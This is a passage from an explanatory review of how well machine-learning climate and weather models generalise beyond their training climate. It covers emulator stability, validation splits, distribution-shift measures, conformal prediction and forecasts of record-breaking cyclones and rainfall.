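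A neural network can make a running climate model unstable. If it makes a small error, its next input is slightly unusual air, on which it may make a larger error, and this can drive the simulation into states that don't occur in a real atmosphere. Kochkov and colleagues made 37 forty-year runs with NeuralGCM, and only 22 remained stable to the end. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) trained several copies of a later version from different random starting weights and kept the most stable.

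A network's offline accuracy, measured without running it inside a climate model, can be a poor guide to how it behaves once it is coupled to one. In a public contest, about 700 teams tried to imitate a detailed cloud model that runs inside each grid cell of a climate model, and hundreds beat a strong existing network offline. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then trained 90 networks, based on five winning designs and the existing one, and coupled them to the climate model. Designs of several different kinds ran stably, which had been hard to achieve before. Extra input variables improved every design offline, but in the running model they reduced one design's drift and made another completely unstable. All the runs used present-day sea temperatures, so they show that these hybrid models can run stably in today's climate but don't test them in a warmer one.

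Developers have found ways to make failures rarer. The network in *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) estimates its own error, and the climate model relies more on a conventional convection scheme when the estimated error is high. The simulations remained stable for at least 20 years. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a learned scheme for cloud droplets and ice for a decade. They credit this run to physical constraints and repeated testing in the coupled model, but the scheme has not yet reduced the model's average biases.

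Two groups reported tests in warmer climates at the European Geosciences Union session *Advancing Earth System Models using Machine Learning* (2026). Grundner and colleagues used machine learning to find a readable equation for cloud cover. It cut cloud errors over the Southern Ocean by 75%, and the model remained physically consistent in significantly warmer climates. Balogh and colleagues replaced a convection scheme with a network that first decides whether convection starts and then calculates its effects. It also remained stable in a warmer climate. These are short conference abstracts, but they are better evidence for hybrid projections than a long run in the present climate.

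Schmidt thinks hybrid models are progressing more slowly than expected. He thinks this is because old climate code is hard to connect to new learning software, and because learned components "sometimes blow up" or produce nonsense more often than conventional ones.

### Simulated futures as training data

Developers can put physics into the training data instead of the model. They run a physics-based model of a cool climate and of a hot one, train an emulator on both, and use it for climates in between, so that it interpolates. O'Gorman and Dwyer found in 2018 that their random forest, which had failed in a warmer climate, simulated the change in climate well once its training data included both climates.

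The Allen Institute for AI has taken this much further with ACE, its family of emulators. One version, ACE2-SOM, learned from simulations with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide concentration of 1997. Its developers coupled it to a slab ocean, a layer of water that warms and cools but has no currents, and tested it at three times the 1997 level. According to the 2026 review by Beucler and colleagues, it reproduced the average climate and the frequency of extreme daily rain. Its rainfall extremes matched those of SHiELD, the physics-based model it imitates, more closely than a run of SHiELD on a coarser 400 km grid did.

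But an emulator that interpolates well between settled climates may fail while a climate is changing. When ACE2-SOM's developers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the ocean correctly stayed cool at first, but the lower atmosphere reached the state of a fully warmed world in about 90 days. In the emulator's training data, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean.

Clark and colleagues designed their simulations with random carbon dioxide to supply the missing combinations. In each run, the concentration was

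*X* = 2ⁿ × *X*₀,

where *X*₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level and *n* was a random number between −2 and 2. The concentration could therefore range from a quarter of the 1997 level to sixteen times it.

In the test with a sea 4 K warmer, the emulator's map of the change in surface air temperature typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 K. It also followed SHiELD's gradual adjustment over the ten years after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Schmidt's claim that current emulators have no climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide is therefore too strong for this one. However, the sensitivity it learned is SHiELD's, and its inputs still omit aerosols and other greenhouse gases.

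### Oceans that jump

Schmidt proposes varying the ocean abruptly as well. Results presented at a workshop at the Allen Institute suggested that near-random ocean temperatures, although unphysical, might be better training data because they help an emulator separate causes from correlations. His example is persistence, the rule that the next few hours will be much like the present.

A small calculation shows why sudden changes help. Suppose the air over a patch of sea follows the rule

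next air temperature = 0.9 × present air temperature + 0.1 × sea temperature,

with one step every six hours. If the sea changes very slowly, the air is always at almost the same temperature as the sea. The rule "next air temperature = present air temperature" then fits the data just as well. Now raise the sea by 4 K. Under the true rule, the air warms by 0.4 K in the first step and by 3.6 K within five and a half days. Under persistence it does not warm at all. If the sea temperature in the training data jumps at random, the air and sea often differ, and the data reveal the 0.1.

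Because the real atmosphere has weather, the true rule would fit slightly better than the other even with a slow sea, but over a six-hour step the advantage can be so small that training misses most of it. Schmidt's proposal would require climate modellers to run physics-based models very differently, which he thinks is feasible. Clark and colleagues' success with random carbon dioxide levels makes the proposal promising, but nobody can check a physics-based model's response to such a jump in carbon dioxide against observations.

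### What a constraint cannot repair

Many developers add corrections that force a learned model to obey a conservation law. This prevents some absurd results, but a model can balance its energy or water perfectly and still respond wrongly to warming. Beucler and colleagues report that a network of the 2018 kind, modified in 2020 to satisfy conservation laws to the limit of computer precision, still had its errors in warmer climates.

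Clark and colleagues tested the two effects separately by training emulators with and without runs in which carbon dioxide varied randomly, and with and without an energy correction. The correction adds the same small temperature change everywhere after each six-hour step so that the global energy budget balances. Without the varied runs, the emulator responded too quickly to quadrupled carbon dioxide, and the correction slowed the response but did not get the timing right. An emulator trained on the varied runs approximately conserved energy even without the correction.

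A correction can also move an error from one variable to another. ACE2-SOM has one that enforces the water budget,

change in water vapour = evaporation − rain and snow.

When carbon dioxide quadrupled, the emulator's water vapour rose far too fast, while evaporation increased only modestly. The correction could balance the water budget only by cutting rain and snow, which at first decreased by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the decrease in SHiELD. A flood planner using that output would get the wrong rainfall even though the water budget balanced perfectly.

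A varied training set also does not guarantee that a long simulation stays realistic. Clark and colleagues' emulator ran stably for 1,000 years in three of four climates. In the fourth, the water in its stratosphere almost vanished in year 506, and the global surface air temperature rose by 1.6 K over about eight years. The team has not found the cause, though its tests suggest that neither the random carbon dioxide nor the energy correction was mainly responsible.

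### Errors that come from the simulator

An emulator trained on simulations may be wrong because it fails to reproduce its simulator or because it reproduces the simulator's own errors. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang separated these two sources of error by comparing three versions of ACE with the datasets they had learned from, SHiELD and ERA5.

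Some errors came from the emulators themselves. In summer, the link between one day's land temperature anomaly and a later day's almost disappeared within 8 days, compared with 12 days in the SHiELD simulator and 11 in the ERA5 reanalysis. The emulators also kept only 17–23% of the summer link between past rain and present evaporation. Soil moisture carries that link in SHiELD and ERA5, but the emulators have no soil moisture variable, and simulating more climates would not add one.

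The errors in hot extremes came mostly from the simulator. In 2001–2010, SHiELD produced 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold used, from 25 °C to 35 °C. The emulator trained on SHiELD reproduced the excess, even though its training data excluded that decade. An emulator of the same design trained on ERA5 generally produced the right number of hot days.

Training on ERA5 gives an emulator realistic hot days but little information about a much warmer climate, while training on SHiELD simulations gives it warmer climates along with SHiELD's bias. More simulated years would not remove that bias, and testing the emulator against SHiELD's simulated future would not reveal it.

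Zhang found that most of the excess comes from SHiELD's average climate over hot land rather than its day-to-day variation. Adding ERA5's daily variations to SHiELD's average seasonal cycle reproduced 88% to 109% of the excess. A planner could therefore remove much of it by subtracting the average bias, if SHiELD's bias will be the same in 2076.

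## Which tests reveal failure before the future arrives?

Since researchers can't yet check a model's estimate for 2076 against the actual weather, they hide part of the data they have, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden part. How much they learn depends on how different the hidden part is from the training data. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, the neural networks that narrowly beat linear regression on randomly chosen days made errors two to three times as large on the warmest days.

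Most of these tests evaluate a method of building models rather than a finished model. After testing, the developers usually retrain on all the data, and the planner uses the retrained model.

### Random splits

In the mildest test, a researcher assigns days at random, for example 90% to training and 10% to testing. This shows whether a model has fitted the noise in its training days, but not how well it will predict in new conditions. Even for old conditions, the test can overstate the model's accuracy, because neighbouring days have similar weather.

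Suppose a day's temperature anomaly has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous day's, and the influence of earlier days passes only through that one. If 10% of days are hidden at random, 81% of the hidden days still have both neighbours in the training data. Anyone who knows both neighbours can estimate the missing day with an error variance of

(1 − 0.8²) / (1 + 0.8²) = 22%

of the total. A flexible model whose inputs reveal the date, as carbon dioxide can, could therefore explain 78% of the variance by interpolating between remembered days.

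Hiding whole blocks of data during training helps keep a model from being tested on records that closely resemble those it has already seen. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) divided California's wildfire days into three-year periods, so that days from one fire would rarely fall on both sides of the split. Records from nearby places can overlap too, since two neighboring gauges record much the same storms. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a network scored lower on rivers absent from its training data than on hidden years of rivers it had trained on. A model meant for ungauged rivers should therefore be tested on hidden rivers, and one meant for a later period on hidden years.

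Some researchers deliberately make the training and evaluation sets alike. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) ranks 20 years by river flow, puts the wettest and driest years into training and the next most extreme pair into evaluation, and continues in this way until it has 12 training years and 8 evaluation years. This is a sensible way to compare models for the present climate, but because the most extreme years always go into training, it doesn't test how the models perform at yearly flows outside the training range.

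### Later years

Hiding the most recent years from a model during training comes closer to real use and can expose a model that has memorised its training period. In this test, cBottle-1.3 stopped matching the winds above the equator after 2014. But the climate of recent years is not very different from that of the years before. In the AI Model Intercomparison Project, models are trained on 1979–2014 and tested on 2015–2024. At the current pace of warming, the midpoint of the test period is about 0.6 °C warmer than the midpoint of the training period, while 2076 would be about 2.1 °C warmer.

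The test is also easier than it looks if the model has already received information about the hidden period, a problem called contamination. Many emulators learn from simulations that run to 2100, and hiding the years after 2014 achieves little if the training data include simulated versions of those years. Models that others have tuned can be contaminated too. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, warns that the developers of the US National Water Model may have calibrated it on some of the benchmark's test years.

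The choice of baseline also matters. *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, an earlier study by Agana Navarro's group (Navarro, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared emulators that predict temperature and rainfall from four gases and particles. The baseline models were trained on 1850–2014 and three simulated futures, then tested on a fourth. Models trained only on 1850–2014 and tested on 2015–2023 mostly had smaller errors than this baseline, by up to 25%. They had less training data, so their errors were probably smaller because nine years close to the training period are easier to predict than a whole century.

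When the group hid one emissions scenario at a time, the error of a network called U-Net rose by 27–69% for the highest-emission scenario but fell by 11–25% for one with fairly high emissions. A plausible reason is that the highest scenario lies at the edge, while the fairly high one lies between others.

In 2026 Agana Navarro and colleagues trained three emulators on data from 1850–2014, with no simulated futures. They used a random 10% of that period as the baseline and tested the emulators on 2015–2023 and on simulated futures up to 2100. Output from two physics-based models stood in for observations, so the table gives two changes in error for each emulator.

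| Emulator | Temperature, 2015–2023 | Temperature, very high emissions | Rainfall, 2015–2023 | Rainfall, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −2.9%, −1.3% | −3.9%, −2.7% | +2.3%, +1.6% | +7.2%, +4.7% |
| ConvLSTM | −3.6%, −2.0% | −4.6%, −3.4% | +1.9%, +0.4% | +6.7%, +3.5% |
| ClimaX | +4.8%, +2.6% | +8.2%, +6.3% | +5.2%, +2.8% | +8.4%, +6.9% |

These small increases offer little reassurance because all three emulators were already inaccurate, and an inaccurate model has less accuracy to lose. Their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 on a scale where the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. ClimaX had the lowest error throughout but also the largest increases. Its developers had pretrained it on historical simulations from the same archive, so even this test was partly contaminated. The firmest result is that rainfall errors rose for every emulator, and rose further under higher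 emissions, while two of the three emulators predicted temperature slightly better than in the baseline.

### Warm years and dry years

In 1986 the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed a more demanding check for river models, the differential split-sample test. To check whether a model can predict how a river will behave in a drier climate, the modeller fits it to the wet years and tests it on the dry ones. For a wetter climate, the modeller does the reverse.

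This creates a large contrast without waiting for the climate to change. At the earlier station, where the temperature of the hottest day of the year has a standard deviation of 2 °C, that day is on average 3.2 °C hotter in the warmer half of the years than in the cooler half. At the current global pace, that much warming would take more than a century. *EvoBench* includes a milder version of this test, which scores river models separately on dry, normal and wet years without restricting the training years. Every model did worse in dry years.

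The test is limited because past years were hot for different reasons than future years will be. A record summer in 1976 might have come from weeks of clear sky over dry soil. By 2076, a summer with ordinary skies could be as hot because the whole atmosphere is warmer. A model that ties heat to clear skies could pass the test and still underestimate the heat of the 2076 summer. The test also leaves less data for training, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained on an equally small random sample. Otherwise the modeller may mistake the effect of having less data for a failure to extrapolate.

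### Measuring the distance between climates

To compare such tests with climate change, researchers need a measure of how far apart two sets of conditions are. Energy distance compares the typical gap between draws from two climates with the typical gap between draws from the same climate:

ED = 2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖.

*X* and *X*′ are independent random draws from one climate, *Y* and *Y*′ are draws from the other, and E is the average. The bars denote straight-line distance, so the formula works for several variables at once. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

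Proxy A-distance uses a classifier, a model that tries to tell which of the two climates a given day came from. If it gets a fraction *e* of unseen days wrong, the distance is

2(1 − 2*e*).

The distance ranges from 0 for a classifier that guesses and is wrong half the time to 2 for one that makes no errors. Chou and colleagues compared present weather on California's fire days with versions adjusted to other climates. For the pre-industrial climate, the distance was 0.405, which corresponds to an error rate of (1 − 0.405/2)/2, or about 40%, only slightly better than guessing. For the end of the century under very high emissions, the distance was 1.378 and the error rate about 16%.

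The table applies both measures to the hottest day of the year at the station with the bell curve.

| Warming | Energy distance | Error of the best classifier | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.28 °C | 40% | 0.39 |
| 2 °C | 1.08 °C | 31% | 0.77 |
| 4 °C | 3.89 °C | 16% | 1.37 |

The two wildfire climates were therefore about as easy to distinguish from the present as warming of 1 °C and 4 °C would be at this station.

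Both measures usually compare only inputs, so they miss a relationship shift. A large distance also doesn't always mean large errors. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study that used COVID-19 data, found that two standard shift detectors flagged a shift in every task but could not distinguish harmless shifts from catastrophic ones.

### Seasons and regions as stand-ins

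The difference between winter and summer is an obvious stand-in for warming, because it is large and every year of the record contains it. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues first checked whether it is a good one. They built 200 small neural networks of varying design to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and a measure of air pressure aloft. They trained each design in two ways:

- on the cooler season of every year, with the warmer season as the test;
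- on all months of 1979–1988, with 2019–2025 as the test.

In three of the four regions, the designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better on the later decades. In the fourth, climate change had too little effect to separate good designs from bad ones. *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, a poster by the same group (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner), reports that the seasonal shift is larger than the climate change in the data, so a design that fails across seasons may still handle the climate change recorded so far.

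They then tested seven network designs that stand in for small-scale processes, such as clouds and convection, inside a climate model. Five were leading entries in the contest that Lin and colleagues later analysed. The data came from a ten-year simulation with a steady climate. The team trained each design separately on every combination of four seasons and four regions, with three random starts each, which produced 336 models. Testing each model on the other three seasons gave 1,008 results.

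Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the raw errors would mislead. The team instead calculated

relative error = error of a model trained on season *i* and tested on season *j* / error of a model trained and tested on season *j*.

A relative error of 1 means that training on the wrong season did not increase the error. On average, relative error rose with energy distance, and this held across regions, types of output and network designs. The correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, so distance accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the variation. In one exception, networks trained on winter predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was farther from winter overall. Spring is closer to winter in the air temperature and moisture that control the radiation coming down from the sky, but a distance calculated over all variables does not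 show this.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested emulator designs for one component of a climate model, in one simulated climate, without running them inside the model. This evidence is narrower than their conclusion that no current emulator approximates the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. In practice a developer would train on all four seasons, so a winter-only network that fails in July does not show that a year-round one will fail in 2076. Testing across seasons is more useful for ranking designs, because it takes little compute and needs no simulation of the future.

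Robustness can also be a misleading goal. For surface radiation, a set of physical formulas with 38 adjustable coefficients lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. An ordinary neural network lost more accuracy but was still more accurate than the formulas in every season. A planner should care about a model's error in the new conditions, not how much that error grew.

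Another test, which needs no new observations, is to flip or rotate the globe in a model's inputs. In *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*, Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) reversed all the inputs north to south, reversed them east to west, or rotated them halfway round the globe, keeping the physics consistent each time. A deterministic model that has captured the physics should produce the same forecast, reversed or rotated to match, apart from rounding errors. The fully learned and hybrid models they tried gave poor and unphysical results, from which they infer that the models rely on statistics tied to particular places.

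That is a warning about regional change, because sea ice and land cover will not stay as they were. It does not prove that the models will respond wrongly to warming, because location may stand in for fixed features that the inputs leave out, such as the Andes.

### Simulated futures

A perfect-model test treats a physics-based simulation as if it were the real world. The researcher fits a method to all or part of the simulated past and checks its predictions against the simulated future. Only this kind of test can cover several degrees of warming and still provide complete data to check the predictions against.

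In *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026) tested 40 downscaling models in the European Alps, New Zealand and South Africa. The models had to reproduce daily rainfall and maximum temperature from a regional physics-based model on a grid of about 10 km. They trained each model once on 1961–1980 and once on both 1961–1980 and 2080–2099. The versions trained only on the past period underestimated the future change.

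The test's inputs were a coarsened copy of the regional model's own atmosphere, so any error must come from the downscaling and not from a mismatch between the large-scale weather and the regional model's local output. In actual use, the inputs come from a global climate model with its own errors, which the test leaves out. Success also means agreement with one regional model, whose biases the downscaling model inherits. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, add that nobody yet knows how long and how varied a simulation must be for a model trained on it to extrapolate reliably.

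A simulated past climate can test a model on new conditions without being hotter than the climate it was trained on. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the steady pre-industrial climate. They then ran it with winds, heat and sunlight from a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit differed slightly. In every region, at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values fell outside the training range. In a run with rising carbon dioxide, the share reached 0.7% around when the gas had doubled.

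The emulator reproduced the pattern of the ocean's response but underestimated its strength, and it missed the slow changes in the deep ocean. So staying within the range of the training data does not guarantee the right response. Subel and Zanna also checked versions saved at different stages of training. Versions with a good average state in the training climate did not necessarily respond well to the ancient one. A developer who stops training when the ordinary score levels off may therefore choose the wrong version.

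**Wildfires in a hotter California.** Chou and colleagues studied extreme event attribution, which estimates how much climate change has altered the odds of an extreme event. They used 17,910 fire days from 2003–2020, including 380 when a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. Their models estimated the chance of such growth from weather and land conditions. They then applied the models to the same days, with temperature and dryness adjusted to match the pre-industrial climate or the climate expected at the end of the century under very high emissions.

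Nobody can observe fires in either of those climates, so the team constructed a truth. They took the probabilities from one of their fitted models as the real ones and drew random fire outcomes from them. They then trained new models on those outcomes and compared the new predictions with the assumed probabilities. The measure was

mean calibration error = |average predicted probability − average true probability|.

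The typical error was 0.00126 in the pre-industrial scenario and 0.00632 in the end-of-century one, five times as large. Extreme growth occurred on 2.1% of the observed fire days, so these errors are about 6% and 30% of the present risk. The team's models put the future risk at roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times today's, so the second error is about 12–20% of the end-of-century risk. The real error could be larger because the constructed truth came from the same family of models.

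The study also compared 25 combinations of learning method and calibration method. In the pre-industrial scenario, calibration error on present data had a median correlation of 0.76 with the error in the attribution estimate. For the end of the century, the median correlation was 0.36. Checking models against present data was a good way to choose one for a climate close to today's, but a poor way for a climate far from it.

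### Withheld events and invented conditions

A researcher can also withhold one type of event from training, such as every hurricane above a certain strength, while keeping the other data from the same years. This tests whether the model can produce events stronger than any in its training data. Each result applies only to the type of event withheld.

Another test changes the forcing in a way the record never did, for instance by warming the whole ocean evenly or removing one input, and compares the model's response with that of a physics-based model or with a physical law. *HydroTuring* (2026) feeds river models invented weather and checks whether water, energy and momentum balance. As storms grew to ten times the largest in the record, a widely used type of flood-forecasting network turned only 7% of the extra rain into runoff, even though the rain far exceeded what the soil could have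 held. Twenty-six of the other checks did not apply to the network, mostly because it does not output quantities such as evaporation, so fewer checks could reveal its errors.

### Warnings at the time of use

Users can also check for signs of failure when they run a model. One method measures how far each new input is from the training data, for example from the nearest training example, and flags anything beyond a set limit. This catches the obvious cases, but it would hardly have flagged the inputs to Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator, even though the emulator's response was too weak.

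Another method trains several models and compares their predictions, which should agree where the training data determine the answer and may diverge elsewhere. The six models in the Californian study all scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on two-thirds of the days with extreme fire growth, they gave conflicting answers about whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. On a typical such day, the highest risk ratio was 4.7 times the lowest. Averaged over all the days, the models agreed on the direction, and the highest ratio was only 1.18 times the lowest. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting averages over many events and warn that either side in a lawsuit could pick the model that suits it.

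Agreement between models is weaker evidence of reliability than disagreement is of failure. In the comparison with the end of the century, the models disagreed about direction on only 18% of extreme days, although calibration error was five times as large. Models can agree because they share a flaw. For example, no tree in a random forest can predict a temperature above the highest in its training data, so on a far hotter day all the trees' predictions will be too low, and the small spread between them will wrongly suggest confidence.

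The spread of an ensemble may also be too small in the first place. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tested emulators on several simulated systems and found that, on most of them, the true value fell outside the ensemble's stated range too often, and more often later in the run. This is a concern for climate projections, which are very long runs.

### Prediction intervals calibrated on the past

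Conformal prediction puts a range with a guaranteed success rate around any model's predictions. The method is simple:

1. Set aside *n* past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each one.
3. For a 90% interval, sort the errors and take the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 90th smallest.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the upper and lower limits.

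The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. If the 99 old errors and the new one are ranked by size, the new one is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. As long as the cases are exchangeable, this holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

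Climate change breaks exchangeability because later cases differ systematically from earlier ones. Suppose the prediction for the hottest day of each year at the station with the bell curve is 35 °C, and a large set of past years gives a 90% interval of ±3.3 °C. After 2 °C of warming, the interval contains the hottest day in only 74% of years, and the hottest day exceeds the upper limit in 26% of years, up from 5%. After 4 °C, the interval contains the hottest day in only 36% of years.

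*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* found such failures in practice. On data like those used for calibration, prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time did so between 84% and nearly 100% of the time. On later test data, the rate ranged from 12% to 100%.

There is a repair for a pure input shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each past error a weight proportional to

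*w*(*x*) = (probability density of input *x* in the new climate) / (its density in the old one).

Past cases that resemble the new climate then count for more. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this restores the guarantee if the ratio is known and the relationship between inputs and outcome has not changed. The ratio for 2076 has to come from a climate projection. Weighting cannot help with conditions for which the old climate has no cases.

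Reweighting past cases also reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted cases come to dominate. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points to a common rule of thumb for this size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight on each case. For a bell-shaped input whose mean rises by *d* standard deviations, the effective size of a large sample is about *e*^(−*d*²) of its original size. With 1,000 past cases, a shift of half a standard deviation leaves about 780 effective cases, a shift of one leaves 370, and a shift of two leaves 18.

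Chou and colleagues used a related form of weighting for their attribution estimates. With the weights, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time in the pre-industrial scenario and 60% at the end of the century, up from 2% and 11% without them.

Prediction intervals calibrated on past records can stay close to their target coverage for a few years. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) calibrated intervals for temperature forecasts on 2017–2018 and tested them on 2019–2021. Methods that calibrated each grid cell separately came close to the 90% target, with no clear drift over the three years. But the failures were clustered. The day-to-day variance in the share of the globe covered was roughly 3 to 10 times what it would be if grid cells were independent. Intervals can therefore have the right average coverage and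 still fail across a whole region in the same week.

Weather forecasters can widen their intervals after a run of failures because they can check a ten-day forecast in ten days, but nobody can check a projection for 2076 until 2076. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) concludes that dependence between nearby times usually does limited damage to the coverage guarantee, and that the real problem is non-stationarity, meaning that the data's distribution changes over time.

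*Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles* (2024) nevertheless applies the method to climate. It trains on part of the historical data, measures errors on the rest and uses them to decide which projections to keep. The resulting ensemble is better calibrated than raw model output in the period with observations to check it against. Its formal guarantee extends to the end of the century only if future projection errors are exchangeable with past ones.

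Predictions of rare events are hard to check even when future conditions match past ones. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) built intervals for river flow that should miss the actual flow on only one day in 10,000, which means 1.4 expected misses in its 38-year test period. If the true miss rate were twice as high, the test would still show no more than one miss about a quarter of the time.

### What no test on past data can settle

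The same arithmetic limits any test of a 100-year level at a single site. Suppose a model's 100-year level is really a 33-year level, and a researcher checks it against ten years of records withheld from the model. There is a 74% chance that the level is never exceeded in those years and the error goes unnoticed. Using many stations helps, but a heatwave affects neighbouring stations together, so a hundred stations provide far fewer than a hundred independent checks.

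The sea-based and gas-based models of land warming described earlier matched in every year of the record, so testing them on a random sample, a later decade or a set of warm years from that record could not distinguish them.

A perfect-model test can separate the effects of greenhouse gas and ocean warming on land, because a simulation can hold the gas concentration fixed while the sea warms. The result depends on the simulator correctly representing how land responds to each. Testing against several simulators shows whether the result depends on which one is used, but simulators share many approximations. If all of them misrepresent the same cloud process, an emulator can agree with every one and still be wrong about 2076.

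## Can learned models predict events beyond their record?

The storms and heatwaves that matter most to planners may be stronger than any in the record, so a learned model has to produce events it has never seen. Studies published in 2025 and early 2026 found that learned weather models did this badly. In October 2026 three groups responded with tests in which newer models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records and cyclone tracks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts a few days ahead.

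### Cyclones left out of the training data

Sun and colleagues tested this question with FourCastNet. Forecasters grade tropical cyclones from Category 1 to 5 by wind speed, and stronger cyclones generally have lower pressure at their centres. The team deleted from the 1979–2015 ERA5 data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They trained FourCastNet from scratch on the rest, five times from different random weights, and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

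Versions trained on all the data forecast these cyclones fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. In versions trained without strong cyclones, storms strengthened more slowly as soon as they neared 988 hPa, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Every run predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

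Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data with a random quarter deleted but all the strong cyclones kept. These did as well as the versions trained on everything, so the failure of the versions trained without strong cyclones was not due to having less data. Ordinary scores did not reveal this failure, because those versions were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

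The reduced data still contained many winter storms from the middle latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa. These did not help the model predict deep tropical cyclones, because winter storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that condensing water vapour releases.

Nor does a missing physical law explain the failure. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

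*g* × (slope of the pressure surface) = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *g* is gravity, *V* the wind speed around the centre, *r* the distance from it and *f* the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. Forcing the model to obey it might make the storms more realistic, but the model that broke the rule and had seen strong cyclones still forecast them.

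### Transfer from other regions

The same experiment had a more encouraging result when strong cyclones were removed from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. FourCastNet still forecast that storms in that basin would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa. It did worse than the version trained on all the data, but matched it on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms.

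Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could forecast an event stronger than any recorded in a given place. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker events and continues the pattern to stronger ones. In translocation, it learns from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way. The difference matters in a warmer climate because translocation is possible only if such weather has already been recorded somewhere.

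One example is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a box of 100 by 100 km around the city. The highest 12-hour total from 1979 to 2021 was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another learned model, forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately, so the case shows that a learned model can match a physics-based model on a local record, but not that it has surpassed one.

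The likely explanation is that GraphCast learned from similar storms in other regions. Neither the southerly winds nor the humidity around Dubai was unprecedented, but together they carried more moisture north than at any other time in the region's record. Between 20°N and 50°N, the training data contained many storms of the same kind with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers also found that inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and eastern Pacific influence GraphCast's forecast of rain over Dubai six hours later. This is weaker evidence because it shows which inputs affect a forecast, not which past storms the model learned from. Proving that GraphCast learned from those storms would require retraining it without them, which the researchers judged too expensive.

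GraphCast showed no sign of extrapolation in the five wettest storms of this kind in 2020–2023. ERA5 had 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, while GraphCast forecast between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead, although wetter storms were in its training data. Blurring is part of the problem. Developers train the model to make typical errors small, and a forecast that puts intense rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain it missed, so a smooth, moderate forecast is safer.

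### The records of 2020

An experiment that retrains a model takes a lot of computation and covers one kind of event. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead collected record-breaking events that occurred after the training data ended for most of the models. For each land cell of a 0.25° grid and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 and counted any later value above it as a heat record. They identified cold and wind records in the same way. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each place and time is counted separately, so one large heatwave produces thousands of records. Because the thresholds are monthly, a mild spell in January can also set a heat record.

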